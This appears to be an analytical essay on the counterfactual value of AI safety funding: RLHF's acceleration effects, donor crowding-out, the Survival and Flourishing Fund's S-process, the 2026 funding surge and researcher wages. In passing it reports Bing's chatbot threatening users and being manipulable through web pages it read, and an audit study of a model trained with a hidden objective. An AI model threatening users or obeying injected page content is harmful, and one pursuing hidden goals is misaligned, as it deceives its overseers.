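Suppose p is 50%, S is 4 and E is −1. If more money for OpenAI does slight harm (M = −2), the grant is worth −1 + 4 − 1 = 2. If it does greater harm (M = −8), the grant is worth −4 + 4 − 1 = −1, even though it is equally additional in both cases. Development banks and malaria funders want p to be low because they assume that the work is good. A donor who suspects that M is negative should hope that p is high, which is why Moskovitz's claim that the money changed little works as a defence.

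One defender of the grant thought that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade for speeding up the AI race by 0.001%. A critic replied that 0.1% might be too much. Neither could say what the real figures were. The same defender thought that safety-minded people working at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. That would be a much larger effect than anything the $30 million did, but the defender did not think the grant was the reason most of those people worked there.

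Karnofsky made a different argument in an interview. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought that without OpenAI, a company that cared less about the risks would have done the same work. If Moskovitz is right that OpenAI would have existed anyway, this argument supports OpenAI but gives a donor almost no information about the grant.

A payment can also cause harm through the incentive it creates, as when refrigerant factories made extra waste gas to be paid for destroying it. The worry about OpenAI is simpler, because the harm would come from OpenAI building more capable AI, as it had always said it would.

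### Human feedback, sooner or later

Christiano also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known example of safety research that may have sped up AI. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 because he thought harder alignment techniques would need the same tools. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022.

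In early 2023 Christiano argued that the work on RLHF had done more good than harm. The researchers developed the method before it was worth much commercially, and he thought that others, such as the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT, would have found it or something equally good once it mattered. In his view, the early start let alignment researchers move on to the next problem. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

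A critic who had argued with him about RLHF for two years thought this was far too low. The critic believed RLHF was nearly the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model it descended from. ChatGPT came out about two and a half years after GPT-3, and the only other capabilities-focused lab to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

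Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, public chat service built on a much better model than the original GPT-3. He argued that training it on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that people were bound to notice how capable these models had become, probably when GPT-4 came out.

A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, and noted that users could manipulate it through the web pages it read. Bing's behavior was some evidence, but one poorly made product isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

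Christiano's and the critic's estimates were closer than their language suggested. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano then said he was probably happy to agree with that. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Both timing estimates cover the whole release, so the share due to RLHF would be smaller.

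The remaining disagreement is about when another group would have had a working version. If one would have had it by mid-2022, the safety researchers gained several years to study it, and ChatGPT would have come out at about the same time. If no other group would have had it until 2024, the researchers' early start may also have brought the boom forward.

There is little independent evidence of when RLHF would have appeared without the grant. The researcher who led much of the early language-model work moved to DeepMind, so an RLHF team there would not show that the idea was about to appear anyway. The leader of the ChatGPT team was also partly motivated by safety.

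The critic also objected that some people had defended the work by saying nobody else would do it, then excused its side effects by saying somebody else would have. This objection applies well beyond RLHF. If a method came two years early, its developers are responsible for two years of both its benefits and its harms. Christiano's position is consistent because he thinks those particular years had a lot of research value and very little commercial value.

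He conceded that much of the follow-up work he had planned failed on the models available at the time and started working only with larger ones. He had expected models about a hundredth of that size to be enough. So part of the head start was less valuable than it seemed, and waiting would have set alignment researchers back less.

### When the labs would pay for it themselves

RLHF had little commercial value in 2017 and a great deal by 2023, and a donor's money is easier to replace once a method has commercial value. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum generalises this into an equilibrium argument, in which AI companies pay for some safety work because accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity, and keep spending until another dollar on safety earns them no more than another dollar on making their models more capable.

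Suppose a company wants $10 million worth of work on stopping its model from giving harmful answers. A donor pays an outside group $2 million to do part of it and publish the results. The company then needs to spend only $8 million, and it puts the other $2 million into capabilities. The amount of safety work is unchanged, and the donor has in effect paid for capabilities work.

GiveWell's formula for displaced money, (1 − p) + p·v, covers this case if v can be negative. If there is a 90% chance that the company would have done the work anyway (p = 0.9), and the money it saves does harm equal to a tenth of the work's value (v = −0.1), the grant is worth 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01 of its face value. Published work can also save money for several companies at once, which would push v lower.

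The calculation assumes that companies cut their own spending by the full amount. Most estimates suggest that governments receiving health aid don't cut theirs by the full amount. A company may also be slow to adopt an outsider's method, or do a worse job when left to itself. The forum post includes the caveat that people who care about catastrophic risk may do the work better than people who only need a model to look safe. It also notes that companies had little commercial reason to do this kind of work until recently, so the argument is weaker against older grants.

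The post also argues that visible accidents make companies and governments take risk seriously, which leads to more safety work, then fewer accidents and less concern. If so, funding that prevents small accidents also removes the pressure that would have led to prevention. The post recommends supporting policy advocacy, treaty verification and ambitious alignment research, which do less to hide early warnings. It also suggests that companies delay some measures for controlling AI systems until those systems are capable enough to be a serious danger.

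That last step needs much stronger evidence than the first argument does. It assumes that accidents will stay small and that governments will draw the right lesson from them, but according to the post, the response can come late or overshoot. A donor can accept that companies will pay for commercially useful safety work without making either assumption.

### Did the safety community start interpretability?

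Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. Sceptics of AI safety funding say companies would have studied this anyway, since customers don't want to buy a black box.

Sceptics ask who would have developed the field's methods without safety donors, and people often reply by describing its progress. In one experiment, for example, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. One of the successful teams searched the training data without using the main interpretability tool. The experiment is evidence that such audits can work, but it doesn't show who would have developed the methods without those donors.

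A rough count of citations is more direct evidence on that question. Over one recent year, interpretability papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the most citations, OpenAI's received fewer, and those of other AI companies far fewer. Companies whose leaders talk most about catastrophic risk tend to do more of this research than others that sell similar products, which suggests that customers' demands are not the whole explanation.

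The count came from a quick search and doesn't adjust for how much research each company publishes. It also doesn't show when the field began. Academics might have built the field a few years later without any safety funding. Anthropic also exists partly because of the community whose influence is in dispute.

For a donor deciding on the next grant, who started a field matters less than who funds it now. Even if safety-minded researchers deserve all the credit for starting interpretability, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now pay for it, and a new outside group could spend a year on a result that one of them was about to publish. The donor would learn more by asking researchers at those companies which problems they have decided not to work on.

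## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and donors who react to one another

When a donor pays for safety research, AI companies and other donors may cut their own spending on the same work. Economists have modelled such reactions for decades. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on the risks of AI, uses a grant process that calculates some of these reactions before anyone pays.

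### Why one gift shrinks the others

Suppose funders A and B have $3 million each, and each wants the same alignment organization's budget to equal what that funder has left for its other projects. Each gives $1 million, so the organization has $2 million and each funder has $2 million left.

Then an outside donor gives the organization $1.5 million. A and B now think it has more than its share, so each cuts its gift to $500,000. The organization ends up with $2.5 million, and each funder has $2.5 million left. The outside gift has added $500,000 to the organization's budget and $1 million to A's and B's other projects. With nine such funders instead of two, the organization would gain only a tenth of the outside gift.

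Peter Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, showed that moving money between donors in such a model doesn't change the total they give. If $500,000 moves from A to B before the outside gift, A gives $500,000, B gives $1.5 million, and the organization still has $2 million. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, worked out when this stops being true. A can't cut its $1 million gift below zero, so taking more than $1 million from A changes the total, as does taking money from somebody who wasn't giving.

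Real donors don't fully offset one another's giving. James Andreoni argued in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) that people also get a "warm glow" from their own giving, so someone else's dollar doesn't fully replace theirs. A foundation may have similar motives, such as wanting influence over a grantee or a record of successful grants. It may also not know what other donors have given.

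### When charities stop asking

*Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) measured the effect of government grants on private donations to more than 8,000 American charities. Each dollar of grants reduced donations by about 75 cents. Almost all of the drop happened because the charities did less fundraising, and very little because donors saw the grant and gave less.

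A $10,000 grant led a charity to spend about $1,370 less on fundraising, which reduced its donations by about $7,270. The charity therefore had $10,000 − $7,270 + $1,370 = $4,100 more to spend on its work. A funder could try to prevent the drop in donations by making continued fundraising a condition of the grant.

British evidence is more encouraging. *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith, 2014) compared charities that received lottery-funded grants with charities that applied but were turned down. Overall, the grants did not crowd out other income, and small charities benefited most.

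The British study is probably the better guide for a small alignment group, because it compares applicants with other applicants, many of them small. The American result is still a useful warning, because an alignment director whose group already has enough money has less reason to apply to other funders, and nobody would see the grants those funders might have made.

### How the S-process divides the money

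Jaan Tallinn has been the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund since it opened in 2019. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the S stands for "simulation". The process works like this:

1. Organizations apply. Most first receive a Speculation Grant, a fast grant that one of about 40 people can approve alone.
2. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do.
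3. The evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much it values letting each one direct another dollar.
5. In a simulation, the evaluators take turns spending small amounts. Each turn goes to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator rates highest, given what everybody has spent so far.
6. The funder looks at the result and adjusts the final amounts.

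Suppose two evaluators, Ada and Ben, are considering a research lab and a training school. They rate each further $100,000 as follows:

| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's rating of the lab | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Ada's rating of the school | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben's rating of the lab | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben's rating of the school | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The funder lets Ada and Ben each direct $200,000, in turns of $100,000. Ada goes first and gives to the lab. Ben also likes the lab best, but it already has its first $100,000. He rates its second $100,000 at 6 and the school's first at 7, so he gives to the school. Ada then gives the lab its second $100,000, Ben gives the school its second, and both applicants end up with $200,000.

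If Ada had directed nothing, Ben would have given $100,000 to each applicant. Ada's $200,000 all went to the lab, but it raised each applicant's total by $100,000. Donors normally have to guess what others would have done, but within a round, the fund can remove an evaluator and run the simulation again.

The funder's trust in the evaluators also matters. If Ada directed $300,000 and Ben $100,000, the lab would get $300,000 and the school $100,000.

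One enthusiastic evaluator can be enough for an applicant to get funding. In 2025 the fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of AI, and one panel of three evaluators accounted for $1,561,000 of it. The fund also adds an artificial evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's, which accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total.

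### Where the next dollar would go

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the results of rerunning the simulation with larger budgets. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, received about 6% of the original money but would have received only $20,000, or 0.4%, of the next $5 million. METR, which tests what AI models can do, received 1.6% of the original money and would have received 4.4% of the next $5 million. A donor who divided money in the fund's original proportions would therefore have given far more to the AI Futures Project, and less to METR, than the evaluators' curves suggested.

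The simulation covers only the money in the round. Suppose Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, would give the lab its first $200,000 anyway. The next money the lab receives would then be its third $100,000, which Ada rates at 3, while she rates the school's first $100,000 at 4. If both evaluators took this into account, the round would give the school $300,000 and the lab $100,000. If they ignored it, the round would give the lab $200,000, and Good Ventures could spend its own $200,000 elsewhere.

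One of the 2026 evaluators thought this was a real problem, writing in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the group paid too little attention to displacing Good Ventures' money and to how long applicants' savings would last. The software didn't draw attention to either, and nobody trained the evaluators to consider them. Some evaluators also drew curves that didn't match their views. One experienced evaluator at first gave every applicant a curve that fell to zero by $1.7 million, then changed some of them after being challenged. An evaluator, possibly the same one, commented that the figure had made more sense in context.

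### Two funders and 115 grants

Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round, but the 2026 main round had two. Manifund reports that the fund recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million in the 2026 main round, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Good Ventures. The fund had expected to distribute $14–28 million.

Tallinn's share was almost the same as the $34.33 million in the 2025 round, so Moskovitz's arrival doesn't seem to have crowded it out. But Tallinn might have given more if Moskovitz hadn't joined, because the number of applications rose from about 120 to about 200, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications in four rounds, found the opportunities much better in 2026. If Moskovitz hadn't joined, he might still have supported some of the same groups through Good Ventures.

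The round went badly in other ways. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs the process, said that it had "created confusion and uncertainty", provoked a backlash from some evaluators, delayed decisions and left out some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. The company has since set up a panel of nine outside organizations to advise on disputed grants, but the panel cannot approve or block them.

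Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that there were too many applications. Each evaluator had a nominal 30 hours to consider more than 200 of them, and Mowshowitz spent much longer. In a written reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the organizers said that evaluators had to skim every application but needed to form opinions on only 50.

The process is also slow and hard to predict. Applications closed in April, and the fund published its recommendations at the end of September. One panel, which the fund had expected to direct $2–4 million, directed $31.22 million. Other donors can't easily adjust their grants to a decision that may be ten times larger than expected. An applicant may also have found or lost other money by the time the fund decides.

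### Everyone wants to be last

In charity, according to Lightcone Commons, "everyone wants to be last", because a funder who waits may find that somebody else has paid. Investors in a company want to be early, because the first ones usually get the cheapest shares.

Suppose a project costs $1 million and each of two funders thinks it is worth $1.5 million. They will split the bill if both offer to pay. The table shows what one funder gains, after subtracting what it pays:

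| | The other funder pays | The other funder waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Wait | $1.5 million | $0 |

If each funder believes there is a 50% chance that the other will pay, paying and waiting are both worth $0.75 million on average, so each may pay or wait with equal probability. That leaves a 25% chance that nobody funds a project that either would have paid for alone. In practice the funders can try again later, but the project's staff may have taken other jobs by then.

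Lightcone Commons, a newer version of the S-process run by Lightcone Infrastructure, tries to solve this with a rule for sharing costs. Funders and evaluators list the order in which they would fund projects, and those who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. In an example from Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), a funder with a budget of $3 million would support a project up to $100,000, and another with a budget of $1 million would support it up to $150,000. They pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000.

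A funder could still cheat by leaving a popular project off its list and letting the others pay. Others may notice, because by default every participant can see the lists. When one funder changes its list, the rest get a chance to change theirs, and the round ends only when everyone has approved. A funder who then fails to pay within two months can't take part again. Mowshowitz accepts that people could game the system to some extent, but thinks it would be obvious. His argument is more convincing for a small group of funders who meet in every round than for strangers who join once.

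A funder can also make its gift conditional on what others give, as Tallinn did in the first round, but this works only if the others believe the funder would withhold the money.

Refunds are another way to discourage donors from waiting for each other to fund a project. Lightcone Commons lets some people make immediate grants from a budget that a funder gives them. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into that person's budget. With an 80% chance of a refund, the early grant costs $2,000 on average. The donor no longer has a reason to avoid projects that others are likely to fund, and the project gets its money sooner.

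The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants work similarly, since they count towards whatever the round later recommends. In 2025, the recommendations covered $6.15 million that applicants had already received, and only $0.59 million in Speculation Grants exceeded the recommendations.

Lightcone Commons also pays evaluators 2% of the money that funders direct through them. This rewards them for earning funders' trust but gives them a small reason to recommend spending money now instead of saving it.

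### Counterfactual credit and Shapley values

When two funders pay for one project, they may disagree about who deserves the credit. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide it. If the funders arrive one at a time, each gets credit for whatever its arrival changes. A funder's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

Take a project worth 100 units of good. If it needs both funders, the one who arrives first achieves nothing and the one who arrives second completes the project. Each funder is second half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 50. If either funder could pay for it alone, the first to arrive gets 100 and the other gets 0, and the average is again 50. Counterfactual credit, which asks what would be lost if one funder withdrew, gives very different answers:

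| | Both funders needed | Either funder enough |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit for each funder | 100 | 0 |
| The two credits added together | 200 | 0 |
| Shapley value for each funder | 50 | 50 |
| What the project is worth | 100 | 100 |

Shapley values always add up to the value of the project, so two funders who report them won't claim the same success twice. But they are a poor guide to decisions. Suppose a project is worth 100 units of good, either funder could pay for it alone, B has already done so, and A could do 30 units of good elsewhere. A's Shapley value of 50 is higher than 30, but paying for the project again would achieve nothing, so A should spend the money elsewhere.

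Counterfactual credit can also mislead funders who plan together. Suppose a project does 100 units of good only if funders A and B both pay for it, and each could do 80 units of good elsewhere. If each assumes the other will pay, joining looks better, because 100 is more than 80. Together they would then do 100 units of good instead of 160. But if B has already paid and can't take the money back, A is right to join. Funders who can talk to one another should compare the total results of each plan before anyone commits.

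### When an outside dollar releases another

Sometimes a gift causes another funder to give more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. It says this can create an implicit match, in which $1 from another funder leads Good Ventures to give about $1 more. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

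Suppose an organization lets Good Ventures supply at most half of its budget. Other donors give $2 million, so the organization accepts only $2 million of the $3 million Good Ventures is willing to give. If a new donor gives $500,000, the organization can accept another $500,000 from Good Ventures. Once other donors have given $3 million, Good Ventures is giving its full $3 million, and further gifts don't increase its grant. If the limit were a third of the budget instead of half, each outside dollar would let the organization accept only 50 cents more from Good Ventures.

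Good Ventures would have spent the released dollar on something else. Let *a* be the value of a dollar to the organization, measured against a value of 1 for a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grants, and let *m* be the number of dollars released. Then

value of an outside dollar = a + m(a − 1).

| Value of a dollar to the organization (a) | Value of an outside dollar with a one-to-one match (m = 1) |
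|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |

If the organization is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, the match adds no value, because it only moves money between equally good uses. A match doubles the value of a gift only if the matching money would otherwise have done no good.

If a limit on Good Ventures' share of an organization's income is restricting its grants, that share should stay close to the limit from year to year, and Good Ventures should give more when other donors do. To check, a donor can ask the organization for three years of income by funder and for its written policy on the limit. Moskovitz now also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the donor should ask whether the organization counts that money as independent of Good Ventures. If it does, the organization will look less dependent on Moskovitz's fortune than it is.

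The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes matching pledges too. In 2025 about $9.7 million of its recommendations depended on outside donations, including $1,392,000 of its recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Applicants who chose pledges got a boost in the simulation, which counted the outside money as part of the benefit. That overstates the benefit if the outside donors would have given anyway, or would otherwise have given the money to another alignment group. In Lightcone Commons, Habryka dropped the boost, and evaluators treat a pledge like any other evidence about a grant.

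### Two to five times as good

Coefficient Giving also says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It offers four reasons, some of which support the claim better than others.

Some good opportunities fall outside what Good Ventures will fund. For example, some conservative groups that work on AI policy may not be a good fit for it. This is a strong reason for another donor to give, because Good Ventures' refusal may be little evidence about the quality of the work, and the donor's money wouldn't replace a Good Ventures grant. *SFF is very suboptimal* offers some support for this, reporting that Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to fund good projects that it won't. However, a different funder might still have paid for the work.

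The limits that grantees set can also justify the whole range of 2 to 5. By the formula above, a one-to-one match produces that range if a dollar to the organization is worth 1.5 to 3 dollars of Good Ventures' marginal grants, which is plausible for an organization that can't accept the money it needs. But if there is only a 50% chance that the limit is holding Good Ventures back, the expected value for an organization with *a* = 1.5 is 1.75 instead of 2.

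Coefficient Giving adds that new funders can correct its blind spots. It admits it was slow to expand its technical safety grants, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which serves several donors, was already paying for some of that work. This is a good argument for having independent funders, but a much weaker one for following Coefficient Giving's own recommendations, since it can't recommend opportunities it has overlooked.

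The last reason is that the field gets too little money, and philanthropic funding for climate work is about 20 times larger. Even if that is true, it also makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more valuable, so it can't explain why an outside donor would do better.

Coefficient Giving has an interest in persuading donors, since it already advises more than 20 of them on AI safety and is looking for others who will give at least $250,000 a year. On the other hand, it admits that its own next grant is worse than those it recommends to others, which does little to promote its own grantmaking. It didn't publish a list of the recommended grants or the calculation behind its range of 2 to 5, so outsiders can't check the range.

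A donor can test a single recommendation by asking Coefficient Giving whether Good Ventures would fund the grant if nobody else did, and if not, why. A good answer is that the organization limits the share of its funding that comes from Good Ventures. If the reason is doubts about the work, the donor is being offered a grant that Good Ventures considered and turned down.

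## The 2026 funding surge and whether money or people are scarce

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving urged other donors to support AI safety, partly because the field had too little money. A year later the field has far more money, and some grantmakers say it is short of people instead. If so, a grant may only raise the salaries of people who already work on alignment, or move them from one group to another.

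### Three times the money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the field's institutions) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

Manifund estimates what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
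|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
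| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | about $17 million | about $53 million |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1,850 million |

Some of the money is counted twice because funders also give to one another. Manifund also includes more of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants than Coefficient Giving does in its own figure. The least reliable entries are the OpenAI Foundation's, which had published no list of its AI resilience grants by November, and Longview's, which comes from hiring materials Longview has since taken down. Without those two funders, the total still nearly triples.

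Much more money could follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts the combined pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in an interview that spending a tenth of that each year would come to about $40 billion (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Only part of that money would go to AI safety. Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026.

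### Where Resolution's staff came from

Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new nonprofit that does alignment research. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, worked on RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind and later as chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

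The Resolution launch post names seven founders, three from AISI and four from Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. More researchers from both places joined them. By August, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. So most of the early staff already worked on alignment.

It is harder to say what they would have done without the grant. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons, moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and starting an alignment nonprofit, so he would probably have left AISI and kept working on alignment anyway. Timaeus had its own staff and research programme. The AISI researchers could have stayed, although Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Some might have joined AI companies, which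 the launch post calls the natural alternative to starting a new organization.

Resolution also launched before it announced the grant. Clark (2026) described the launch in *Import AI 461* on June 15, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the grant announcement to the week of July 10. Resolution says the process took six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmed grant, so the founders were already talking to Coefficient Giving by the end of May. They may have launched because they expected the money, so the early launch doesn't show that Resolution would have existed without it. Without the grant, Resolution might have opened with a smaller budget or found another funder. The founders had initially hoped to raise $100–150 million.

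### New people and moved people

Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. Here is an invented breakdown of 60 staff, to show how a donor could separate the people a grant adds to alignment from those it moves:

| Where they worked before | Staff | Would have worked on alignment anyway | Added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment nonprofits and government teams | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Safety teams at AI companies | 10 | 7 | 3 |
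| Other academic fields | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Building more capable AI | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 38 | 22 |

In this example, the organization has 60 staff, but the field has gained 22 people. Of the staff, 34 left alignment jobs that they would otherwise have kept. If their former employers fill half of those jobs with people new to alignment, the field gains another 17.

Moving people can also make them more productive. Resolution argues that alignment groups now share ideas perhaps every six months, and that researchers in one building could do so all the time. It also plans to spend heavily on computing, including AI models that help with proofs and experiments. If these changes made the 38 people 30% more productive, that would be like adding about 11 researchers. Nobody has tested the claim, and Resolution had an obvious interest in making it.

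Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other groups. It also doesn't plan to train researchers who still need much mentoring. But its September 2026 job advert, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, invites applicants moving into alignment from other fields, and lists philosophy, psychology and mathematics among the relevant subjects. Such hires are more likely to be new to alignment than the founders were.

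Coefficient Giving could use the $52 million to encourage Resolution to hire from outside alignment. If its definition of successful hiring gave more weight to those hires, Resolution would have less reason to recruit from other alignment organizations.

### When a bigger budget buys higher pay

Economists have studied the same problem in government research funding. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) starts from the premise that the number of scientists changes little when pay rises, since it takes years to train one. When the US government spends more on research, employers compete for much the same people, and a significant part of the money goes into higher wages.

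How much goes into wages depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. Spending on salaries is the number of researchers times their average pay. If the elasticity is *e* and salary budgets double, then

pay is multiplied by 2^(1/(1+e)), and the number of researchers by 2^(e/(1+e)).

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Rise in the number of researchers |
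|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74% | 15% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 68% |

Goolsbee found that government research spending raised wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was related to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. A general trend in engineers' pay is therefore less likely to explain the result.

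Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government spending produces may be 30 to 50% too high because the spending raises wages. If so, the real effect is 67 to 77% of the usual estimate, which is still a good deal of research. But higher wages also raise costs for companies that receive no government money, and so crowd out some of their research.

Later evidence from the Netherlands also shows an effect on pay. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a tax scheme that covered part of companies' wage bills for research staff from 1997 to 2004. When the share of wages it covered rose by 10%, wages rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run, so the effect did not fade over time.

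Compared with these cases, the supply of workers in alignment may be easier to expand for some roles and harder for others. Aeronautical engineers can't be trained in a year, but many software engineers could move into alignment quickly, and alignment funders are too small to push up the pay of software engineers in general. People with years of experience in alignment theory are a much smaller group, and a few nonprofits, government teams and AI companies compete for them, so a large grant is more likely to raise their pay.

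### What it costs to compete with the labs

Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talented staff. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually do, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

In early 2025 Timaeus advertised research jobs at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. Resolution, which absorbed it, advertises in-person jobs at $236,000 to $930,000, and strong research scientists typically start at $236,000 or $346,000. Location explains part of the gap, since Timaeus hired remotely and Resolution is mostly in Berkeley. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists Resolution's lowest remote salary as $141,000, about the same as Timaeus's highest.

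An across-the-board pay rise also goes to people who would have stayed without it. Suppose a nonprofit has ten researchers on $250,000 each, and two of them will leave for AI companies unless it pays more. A funder raises all ten to $400,000. The nonprofit now spends $4 million on ten people instead of $2 million on eight, so each of the two it keeps costs an extra $1 million. If five would have left, the extra cost is $550,000 each. The nonprofit could save money by raising only the pay of people with outside offers, but that would give everyone a reason to seek one.

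The gain also depends on what the two would have done at the AI companies. If they would have joined a safety team, the funder has kept them in a more independent job, which may or may not be worth $1 million each. Keeping them is worth more if they would have made models more capable.

When a grant raises pay at one organization, other nonprofits bear part of the cost. A group with a fixed salary budget of $1 million can employ five people at $200,000 each, but only four if it has to pay $250,000 to compete with better-funded organizations. No report on the grant will count the lost research position.

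### Training as the other route

Romer (2001) argues in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that US policymakers subsidised companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train enough of them. An alignment funder faces a similar choice between paying for jobs and paying for training.

MATS is the best-known example. Most of its alumni work in the field, but many might have entered it anyway. Asking alumni what they would have done without it would help somewhat, but people tend to credit a programme they enjoyed, and those who left the field are less likely to reply.

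Data on the applicants MATS narrowly rejects would be better evidence. Judging by its admission rate, MATS attracts roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants for each cohort of about 100. A researcher could compare the 100 fellows with the 100 best applicants who didn't get in. If 80% of the fellows and 40% of the others worked in AI safety two years later, the gap would be 40 percentage points, give or take 13. Some of that gap would still reflect MATS's skill at picking people, so it would be fairer to compare the rejected applicants with only the lowest-ranked fellows, if there were enough of them.

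Even a fair comparison would miss the effect on people who lose out on jobs to trainees. If alignment organizations have only 60 openings and would fill them all anyway, training 100 people changes who gets the jobs, and perhaps how well they do them, but not how many people are hired. Training adds more when employers have money but can't find suitable staff. The 2026 surge therefore probably makes training more valuable, provided that employers will hire people with little experience.

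Plenty of people want to enter the field. The UK AISI received over 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Many applicants may have been relabelling research they already did, but a general shortage of people still seems unlikely. The field is short of founders and of experienced researchers who can run projects.

### Is grantmakers' time the limit?

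Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks the field is short of people who can find and check good grants. In a May 2026 post for the organization, he estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If it hires one fewer, he wrote, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned, and it had extended its application deadline because too few people applied.

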